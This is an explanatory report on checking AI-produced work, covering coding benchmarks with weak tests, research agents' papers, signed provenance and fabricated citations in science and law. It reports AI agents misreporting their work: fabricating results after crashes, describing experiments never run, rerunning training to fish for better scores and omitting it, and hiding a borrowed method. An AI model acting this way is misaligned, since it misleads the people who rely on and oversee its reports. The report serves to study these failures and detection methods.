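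When the team changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve it from the new text. The team kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the tests. This is a good check on unfair rejections of correct solutions, but it does little to find tests that are too weak, because a competent engineer's solution would pass those too.

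Claude Opus 5 passes all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4 percent. Much of the apparent weakness of the models was evidently due to faulty tasks. But the solutions that pass may include incorrect ones, and Dan and colleagues say they could not rule out memorization.

The table may also understate the number of weak tests. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a model kept failing them, and part of the SWE-bench Pro repair also started from failed attempts. Investigating failures can reveal tests that reject correct code, but people have less reason to investigate passes. When Ma and colleagues checked passes on the older benchmark, they overturned nearly a third of them.

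Newer benchmarks have similar faults. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve promoted its own benchmark, DeepSWE, partly by criticizing SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve said that SWE-bench Pro's graders had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. DeepSWE's checks are handwritten for each task. In *Veritas* (2026), researchers deleted one block of changes from each of DeepSWE's reference solutions, and in 36 of 106 tasks the checks still gave the incomplete solution full marks. *Veritas* also reports confirmed cases of wrongly accepted solutions in 6 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another recent benchmark.

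### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to grade what maintainers care about in addition to what tests can measure. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of its benchmark, from June 2026. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed the conditions under which they would merge a solution. A solution that misses any blocking condition scores zero. Meeting the other conditions, such as readability, adds to the score.

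Before a task is added, its author tries to pass the grading with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. She also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. For problems like `get_annotation`, a language model can adjust the tests to match the names the solution uses. Language models also grade some matters of style, so they are now part of the trusted base.

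One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same as if it had used the function for every line, so both versions would pass the same tests of the program's current behavior. The code still fails the maintainers' criteria, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of the warning.

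Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has bigger tasks from more projects and 43 percent more blocking conditions. Many of the new conditions concern thoroughness. If the issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the model has to fix both. Tests written only for the reported bug would not detect a failure to fix the other one. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on version 1.1.

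Two models have results on both FrontierCode 2.0 and the repaired SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro V2, tasks passed | FrontierCode 2.0, score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 42.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 17.7% |

The two look equally good on the tests alone. The FrontierCode tasks are different and probably harder, so stricter grading can't be the only reason the two score differently there. The FrontierCode score also isn't a pass rate, because a solution that meets every blocking condition can still lose points for style. The share of mergeable solutions may therefore be higher than the score.

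Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81 percent less often than SWE-bench Pro, but this is Cognition's measurement of its own product. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition has kept the tasks private so that models can't memorize the answers in training, the problem that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. But this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the tests, which is how they found the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

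## Reported experiments, invented data and signed records

AI agents now run experiments and write them up as papers, often with the code and data attached. Suppose one of these papers reports that people who took a sleeping pill slept an hour longer than people who took a placebo. A reader who concludes that the pill works is accepting three claims:

- The code, run on the data file, gives a difference of one hour.
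- The numbers in the file are hours that real people slept.
- The comparison was fair, so the pill explains the difference.

Rerunning the code checks only the calculation. It doesn't show whether the data are authentic or whether the design supports the conclusion.

### A trial that never happened

This is the complete data file for the sleeping pill, in hours of sleep:

| Group | Hours slept by each person | Mean |
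|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.0, 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Pill | 7.2, 6.9, 7.4, 7.0, 6.5 | 7.0 |

A short script computes the difference of 1.0 and a p-value of about 0.0009, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the pill did nothing. The script will give the same answers on any computer, but the ten numbers are fictional and nobody took the pill.

Someone who ran a real trial of a pill and someone who made up ten numbers can both hand over a data file and a script. The two files are hard evidence that the data gives the reported result, but they are not hard evidence about the pill. A larger fake dataset is just as easy to reproduce, because a random-number generator started from the same number, called a seed, produces the same thousand imaginary patients every time.

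Real data can mislead too. If the placebo group slept on a noisy hospital ward and the pill group slept at home, the noise could explain the whole one-hour difference in sleep.

Rerunning code is still worthwhile, because it can expose numbers that the code doesn't produce. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 188 repositories of agent-written code and reports. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the other 96, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the report's claims. One report in the collection credited an improvement to a statistical technique, but the code used a different one. Seven of the 96 repositories gave a model access to test data or answers that it should not have had. This fault can inflate a score, and rerunning the code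 can still reproduce the inflated score exactly.

Shen and colleagues found no invented datasets in the 96, though they had already excluded the repositories with missing data. They also warn against treating every failed rerun as a false report. In one case the rerun scored 30.66 instead of 32.24 because a file that should have held a trained model held a web page.

### The fake clinical trial of 2023

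In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to invent a clinical dataset. They asked it for data comparing two corneal transplant operations and told it which one should do better. GPT-4 produced results for hundreds of fictional patients that favored that operation, although real trials had found the two about equally good.

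The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester to examine the data. They found several signs of invention:

- Many patients had a first name that didn't fit their recorded sex.
- Too many ages ended in 7 or 8.
- Patients' eye measurements before surgery had no relation to their measurements afterwards.

A forger who knows about these checks can fabricate data that passes them. In a 2025 follow-up, Taloni's group told a customized version of GPT-4o how to avoid such signs of fabrication, and its datasets showed fewer of them. Passing a check is much weaker evidence once the sender can run it privately and keep revising, as with software tests that the programmer has already seen.

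Older checks look for numbers that cannot be right. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) mentions two from psychology. The GRIM test checks for impossible averages. For example, if 25 people each give a whole-number answer, the mean must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported mean of 3.47 is wrong. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. When its developers applied it to about a quarter of a million p-values, they found at least one that didn't match in around half of the papers.

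Both tests can detect numbers that somebody mistyped, miscalculated or made up one at a time. A dataset that an AI system invented row by row will pass them, because its averages and p-values follow from its rows. Forensic checks can still catch a careless fake, but nobody has established an upper bound on how often they miss a careful one.

### When agents report work they didn't do

Taloni's group asked for false data, but research agents have also produced it without being asked. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data. The agent's logs show that this often happened after a program crashed or software was missing. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent generated plausible results and carried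 on, even when told not to fabricate any.

The eight-out-of-ten result comes from a small sample and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The model tested also dates from early 2025. Human reviewers mostly read the papers and caught fabrications by noticing implausible values, such as a score of 0.65 where random guessing should have given about 0.5. The AI judges could also inspect the code and logs, and they found more cases.

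*YouRA* (2026), which introduces a research system of the same name, reports a later comparison using newer Claude models. Two automated analyzers agreed that 27 of the system's 30 papers used real data, compared with 11 of 30 from the agent that Chen and colleagues had built. The agent's other 19 papers were not necessarily fraudulent, because a paper can use synthetic data honestly. Automated flags for faked results also need checking, since people reviewed 85 of them and confirmed 64.

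The largest recent test is more demanding. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted every follow-up with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit, and they were given all the conditions for a pass in advance. None of the 135 papers they wrote met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

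| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check, out of 15 | Average share of integrity conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Five others | 0 | 54.4% to 65.3% |

Each paper had about 18 integrity conditions and had to meet all of them to pass. An agent that met each condition independently 95 percent of the time would pass only 40 percent of the time. So 114 failures out of 135 don't mean that 114 papers were mostly false, though the results in the lower rows of the table are bad however they are interpreted.

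GPT-6 Astra was the judge and also came first, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking of the groups is therefore better supported than the pass rates.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand to see what was wrong with the numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For instance, an agent might give a standard deviation where the sentence calls for a mean.

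This defeats the most obvious automated check, which is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. That check accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter one, which works as follows:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label and location share with the sentence or table cell in the paper.
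3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys.
4. It certifies the original number only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy's.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files had 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, and the program did not certify the result.

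Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and more than half of the rest were traceable too. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number came from the right place in the files, but a missing certificate is only weak evidence that it didn't.

The agent wrote those files itself, so even a certified number could be invented. The program would have certified a made-up value if the agent had typed it under the right label.

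### Authentic experiments that don't support the conclusion

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which the agents ran real experiments and then misrepresented their findings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. Their task was to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had recently invented SDPO, and neither model had seen it.

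Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and leaving out gains from outside the task's scope. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made their experiments look better than they were. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own at all.

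Suppose a new method is useless, and its scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Anyone who retests the saved model from that run on the same questions will get the same high score, so the number is reproducible and the experiment is real. To discover that the method does nothing, they would have to train a new model or see a record of all ten runs.

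GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested later, scored better than either of them. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it built its method from a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention this in its write-up, although its logs show that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

Agents can also report their work honestly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days for each question, a large computing budget and several AI reviewers. The papers' human authors graded Claude's work on a scale from 1 to 6. One of Claude's papers received a 2 and the other a 1, both of which mean rejection.

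The agents did the engineering well and supplied a script to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. Subagents, which the main agents used as assistants, misreported results five times, but the main agents had instructions to double-check and caught all five.

The weakness was in the reasoning. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data was receiving inputs unlike its training data. It tried six signals, none of which worked well enough, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An AI reviewer had made the same objection, but the agent responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

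The agent ran its own AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether the reviewers could recognize a bad paper or would have rejected any paper.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left out its repeats in Epoch AI's test. This time Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The difference may be because Epoch AI had given it a score to beat. There were too few runs to tell how much the task matters, but Sol's good conduct in one study did not guarantee it in the other.

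### How a digital signature works

If an agent controls its own records, somebody else has to vouch for them. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who vouches for it. The usual way to attach it to a file is with a digital signature. The signer has two keys, which are numbers or sets of numbers. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.

RSA, a widely used signature method from the 1970s, uses very large numbers, but small ones show how it works. Suppose a laboratory's private key is 27 and its public key is the pair 3 and 55.

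1. **Hash.** The laboratory runs the data file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of limited length. Changing one digit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Suppose the hash is 13.
2. **Sign.** The laboratory raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. This is the signature, and the laboratory sends it out with the file.
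3. **Verify.** The reader hashes her copy of the file and gets 13. She then cubes the signature, which gives 343, and divides by 55. The remainder is also 13, so the signature is valid.

If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 14, the signature 7 would no longer match. A forger would need a number whose cube leaves the remainder 14. Here he could try 1, 2, 3 and so on until he reached 9, which works. He could also factor 55 into 5 × 11 and calculate the private key. Real RSA uses a number more than 600 digits long in place of 55, and nobody knows how to do either on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. (Real hashes are much longer too, and the method adds some padding before signing.)

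A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true. If the laboratory signed the ten fictional sleep times, the signature would still verify. In Bull and Watson's terms, the signed file is a document available only to the holder of the key, whether or not the sleep times are real.

Who holds the signing key matters for an AI agent's experiments, because an agent that can use the key can sign an invented log. If the computing system signs each log as soon as a run ends, with a key the agent can't access, the agent can't change the log afterwards without detection. Each log can also include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting a run from the middle breaks the chain. A complete chain would have revealed the repeated runs in Epoch AI's test.

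But an agent could write a program that prints 0.87487 without measuring anything, and the system would sign an accurate log of that program's output. Someone would have to read the code to notice.

### C2PA and signed photographs

The most familiar system of signed provenance is for images. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard that some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators use. A camera that supports the standard hashes the picture, adds information such as the time and the camera model, and signs the result with a key stored in the camera. Editing software can add a signed record of each change.

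A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks a certificate from an organization the software trusts, which confirms whose key it is. The viewer therefore relies on that organization, on the manufacturer, and on the camera keeping its key secret and signing only what its sensor recorded.

In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that Nikon's Z6III camera did not meet the last condition. He used the camera's mode for combining several exposures to blend an existing image with a new, nearly blank frame, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. The hash and the signature worked correctly. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. Even a camera without this fault will sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a fake image.

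A missing signature proves little, because most cameras don't add one and many websites remove it when users upload a picture. An honest photographer often has no signature to show, unlike a licensed seller of spirits in the 1845 case, who could show a licence.

### Attacks on the mathematics

The security of signatures also depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. C2PA's standard was developed around RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore adopted a replacement, ML-DSA. Its security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

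NIST chose ML-DSA through a public selection process that began in 2016, and it published the standard in 2024. In the years between, cryptographers tried to break the candidates. They didn't break ML-DSA, but they did break some others. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to work out a private key for Rainbow, another finalist among the signature methods, in a weekend on a laptop.

There is good evidence that ML-DSA is secure, but no proof. Nobody has proved that the lattice problems it relies on are hard. Confidence in them comes largely from years of failed attacks, and a person or an AI system could still find a better attack.

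A broken signature method would do more lasting damage than a bug in a proof checker. People can recheck an old Lean proof with a corrected kernel, but rechecking an old signature would not distinguish it from a backdated forgery. They would need another record that the signed file existed before the method was broken, such as a dated third-party signature made with a different method.

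## Fabricated citations in papers and court filings

Writers cited sources to show where a claim came from long before digital signatures existed. No key protects a citation, so anyone can type one, but citations still worked fairly well as evidence for two reasons. First, inventing a convincing one took effort. A forger needed a plausible title, authors who work in the field, and a journal, year and page numbers that fit together, and could often have found a real source with the same effort. Second, any reader could look the citation up, so a forger risked exposure for as long as anyone kept the document.

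Language models can now write a well-formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist as quickly as a reference to a real one, and the user may not know which she has. But looking up a reference is as easy as ever, so a citation can still be hard evidence that a source exists, though only for a reader who looks it up.

### Existence, support and truth

Suppose a report states that a sleeping pill adds an hour of sleep, and cites a 2021 paper by Smith. A careful reader would check three things:

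- The paper exists.
- It reports that the pill adds an hour.
- The pill really does add an hour.

A database search can usually confirm in seconds that a cited paper exists. Someone has to read the paper to confirm that it supports the claim, and someone may have to run another trial to confirm that the claim is true. If Smith's paper is real but about caffeine, the citation passes the database search but doesn't support the claim. If Smith invented the data, the claim may be false even though the paper supports it.

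Lawyers cite court decisions to show what the law is, so for them a decision's truth is mostly a matter of whether it still counts. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. Lawyers can catch nonexistent cases with a free lookup tool and overturned decisions with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Only a careful read catches a real case that doesn't support the point.

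### 146,932 invented references

The largest study of invented references covers existence only. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three of them, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers. The check had three steps:

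1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large academic databases. This matched 95.1 percent of the references.
2. A language model removed items that weren't academic works, and the software extracted the remaining titles again more carefully. That left 1.54 percent without a match.
3. The software searched Google Scholar for those. A reference that still had no match counted as unmatched.

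An unmatched reference may be real, since it may come from a journal that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched rate was steady until late 2022 and then climbed, and they attribute the increase to invented references. Suppose 1 percent of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3 percent have none now. Out of a million new references, 13,000 would be unmatched, and the method would estimate that 3,000 were invented, without identifying which ones.

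By August 2025 the increase came to 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts work in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025. Most of the growth was in papers where no more than a tenth of the references had no match, so a few junk papers don't account for it. The pattern suggests that authors are accepting an AI tool's references without looking each one up.

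The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. If authors had begun to cite more work that the databases hadn't indexed yet, the estimate would be too high. But the increase was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggests more AI use, as expected if AI were the cause. The matching was lenient about spelling and formatting, so Zhao and colleagues think the true number is probably higher.

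Moderators and journals missed most of these references. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but they reject papers for other faults, and by August 2025 the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in rejected papers as in accepted ones. An estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references still got through moderation. Zhao and colleagues also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. After peer review, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained.

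Smaller audits have found the same problem at AI conferences, whose authors presumably know these tools better than most. Zhao and colleagues cite reports by the company GPTZero of more than 50 invented references at ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. They also cite a study that found about 300 affected papers at the ACL conferences on language processing. Researchers in these fields use AI unusually heavily, so the counts are a poor guide to science in general.

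### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) tried to identify each invented reference. Their audit covered 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number, which identifies one record in the PubMed database. Software compared each reference with the record under its number. Where the two differed, filters and a language model removed formatting slips, and the software searched four databases for the cited title. A reference counted as fabricated only if the title was in none of the four.

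The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their rates of invented references there differ by a factor of about 20. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at about one reference in 370 for August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, which is one in 7,700 at about 39 checked references per paper.

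Most of the gap probably comes from the PubMed numbers. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could detect an invented reference only if it had another paper's number. Invented references without a number were among the 23 percent that the audit left out, along with websites and books. Topaz and colleagues also discarded doubtful cases one by one, while the baseline method counts the whole increase. In a test on 500 entries, 91 percent of the references their software flagged as fabricated were fabricated, but they did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

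One in 277 is therefore close to a minimum. The estimate of 146,932 is less certain but better reflects the scale of the problem. Only the *Lancet* audit gives journals a list of papers to correct, and Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

In 2023 two lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. After opposing counsel reported that the cases did not exist, the lawyers kept defending them. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line that other judges have since quoted.

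Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The legal data company Vaquill counted the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

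Some courts have gone beyond fines. In June 2026, a federal appeals court in the western United States fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing there for six months. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026)). In one of them, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented.

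Arbitrators and judges have also failed to catch invented sources. Charlotin's database includes a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled for relying on nonexistent authorities. Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database attributes the invented citations to both the prosecutor and the judge.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert counts 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. But cases reach the database late. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, 944 of the 2,334 cases predate 2026, and more than 200 of those were missing when Bloomberg Government reported the total in December. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too, perhaps by enough to erase the decline.

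### Real cases, false descriptions: *Leiske v. Kidd*

A brief can mislead a court without inventing any cases. Richard Rollo represented the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. On 22 January 2026 he filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law. The next day Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

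The corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* (2002) for the principle that fiduciaries, the people who manage a company on others' behalf, nearly always have a financial stake in line with the company's. *Perconti* exists, so a lookup finds it. But the judge, Lori Will, noted in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that the principle doesn't appear in the decision, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit. Someone skimming the decision might miss the mistake, because both subjects concern fiduciaries and money. A citator wouldn't reveal it either, since it tracks whether a decision still stands, not whether a brief describes it correctly.

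Rollo told the court that the authorities "are real" and that they supported his arguments. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it did not support his arguments. Removing the quotation marks had also made the brief harder to check, because a reader can test a quotation by searching the decision for the exact words but has to read the decision to catch a false paraphrase.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not penalize his firm. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and Rollo chaired its AI subcommittee. He later accepted full responsibility. His clients still won the fee dispute. Misdescribing *Perconti* left their argument without that support, but it didn't show that their position was wrong.

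### Why people skipped a one-minute check

Looking up a reference takes about a minute, so an author could check a typical paper's references in less than an hour. But since most references are real, checking seldom uncovers an invented one. A reviewer who spent a minute on each reference would find one about every six hours at the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, and about every 128 hours at Topaz and colleagues' rate. Reviewers usually work unpaid and get no credit for finding invented references, so they have little reason to check.

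Authors have more at stake, but they can easily assume that someone else has checked. Rollo gave the task to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. Old habits probably matter too. When inventing a reference took effort, readers could usually trust a plausible one without looking it up.

Courts have an advantage over journals in catching false citations, because a lawsuit usually has an opponent who gains by exposing them. Rollo's opponents needed five days to do so. Similarly, in Lipman's example of the two lawyers, the judge learns the true damages because one lawyer wants to refute the other. Nobody gains much by exposing an invented reference in a medical paper, which may be partly why so few journals have corrected the ones that Topaz and colleagues found.

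### Automated reference checking

A program can look up every reference before an editor or a judge reads the document. Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals do this at submission. For court filings, the Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers a tool that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its collection.

Such programs raise many false alarms. The first search in Zhao and colleagues' pipeline failed to match 4.9 percent of references, or about two in a typical paper, and most of those turned out to be real or not academic works. If a journal rejected papers on that basis, most of the authors it turned away would be honest. Topaz and colleagues filtered much more carefully, but at 91 percent precision, about 360 of their 4,046 "fabricated" references are probably something else. That is accurate enough for asking an author to look again, but not for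 accusing anyone of fraud without a further check.

False acceptances are rarer, but they could become more common. A lookup depends on its database, and invented references are getting into databases. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that they couldn't link to any real publication. The last step of their own check accepted a reference if several papers had consistently cited the same title, so it could have accepted an invented paper. A lookup that takes the reader to the document itself, as the Free Law Project's does, avoids this problem.

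An AI system can also run the lookup itself before it hands over its text. This weakens the evidence much less than seeing software tests in advance does, because revising a reference list can't make a missing paper exist. A list that passes a reliable lookup therefore contains only real papers, but they may not support the claims. The easiest way to replace a rejected reference is with any real paper on the same subject, which would pass the lookup but might be no more useful to the reader than the one it replaced.

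### What penalties change

A penalty gives the author a reason to check, but the typical fine is small. Suppose that checking a brief properly takes a lawyer two and a half hours at $300 an hour, or $750. If the fine is $3,000, skipping the check is cheaper unless the chance of being fined is more than one in four. Suspension, bad publicity and lost clients make the total loss much larger for a lawyer, but they matter less to people who represent themselves. Of the fifty most recent cases in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 28 involved such people, and the database lists no monetary penalty in any of those 28.

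Courts have also begun to reward lawyers who admit mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. This incentive is sensible because the lawyer who wrote a brief knows best how it was written and can correct it soonest.

Penalties work best against invented sources, because a lawyer can't plausibly defend citing a case that doesn't exist. A lawyer who misdescribes a real case can claim a difference of interpretation, and will sometimes be right.

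### Are misdescribed sources replacing invented ones?

Invented references are probably disappearing. Stanford researchers took prompts from studies of 50 well-known model behaviors, many of them faults, and gave them to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never invented references, according to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"). The *Lancet* audit found the rate still rising in early 2026, but many researchers would have written the audited papers months earlier, with older models.

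There is less evidence about misdescribed sources. Of the same fifty cases in Charlotin's database, 42 involved at least one invented source and 15 involved a misdescribed real case. Only six had false quotations or misdescribed cases and nothing invented. Courts were therefore still dealing mainly with invented sources in the spring of 2026. But the database includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a misdescribed case is much easier to miss than an invented one.

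Zhao and colleagues believe that scientific papers already cite real sources for claims those sources don't support more often than they cite invented ones, though they did not measure this. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that legal research tools with access to a database of real cases still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Hicks mentions a newer test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

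As invented sources disappear, misdescribed ones will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if their number doesn't grow. Finding out whether it is growing is harder, because people misdescribed sources long before ChatGPT and nobody has a pre-2023 baseline like the one for unmatched references. Researchers would have to check citations from before and after 2023 against the works they cite. At twenty minutes each, reading the sources for 1,000 citations would take a person more than 330 hours. Language models could do it faster, but Zhao and colleagues say reliable methods for detecting this kind of error are still under development.

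## Written arguments that look valid: the First Proof project

A reader can check a citation by reading the source. A proof written in ordinary language often can't be compared with anything, so the reader has to follow the argument. Mathematicians have relied on such proofs for centuries, mostly with good results. But an AI system can write a plausible proof of a false statement, and whether anyone accepts it depends on who reads it and how carefully.

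### A false proof in three steps

Suppose we have a rule for when two numbers "match". Under one such rule, numbers match if they have the same last digit. This rule works in both directions (if a matches b, then b matches a), and it carries over (if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c). Every number also matches itself. Here is a proof that any rule with the first two properties must have the third:

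1. Let a be any number, and let b be a number that a matches.
2. The rule works in both directions, so b matches a.
3. Since a matches b and b matches a, the rule carries over and a matches a.

The claim is false. One counterexample is the rule that two numbers match exactly when both are even. If a matches b, then b matches a, and if b also matches c, then a matches c. But 3 doesn't match itself, because 3 is odd.

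Steps 2 and 3 are fine. The mistake is in step 1, which assumes that a matches something. Under the new rule, 3 matches nothing, so there is no b to choose. The same three lines would be a correct proof if every number had at least one match, so the reader has to notice that this assumption is missing and can't find the fault from the wording alone. A proof assistant's kernel would reject step 1 until the author supplied b, but a human reader might not ask for it.

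### Ten unpublished problems

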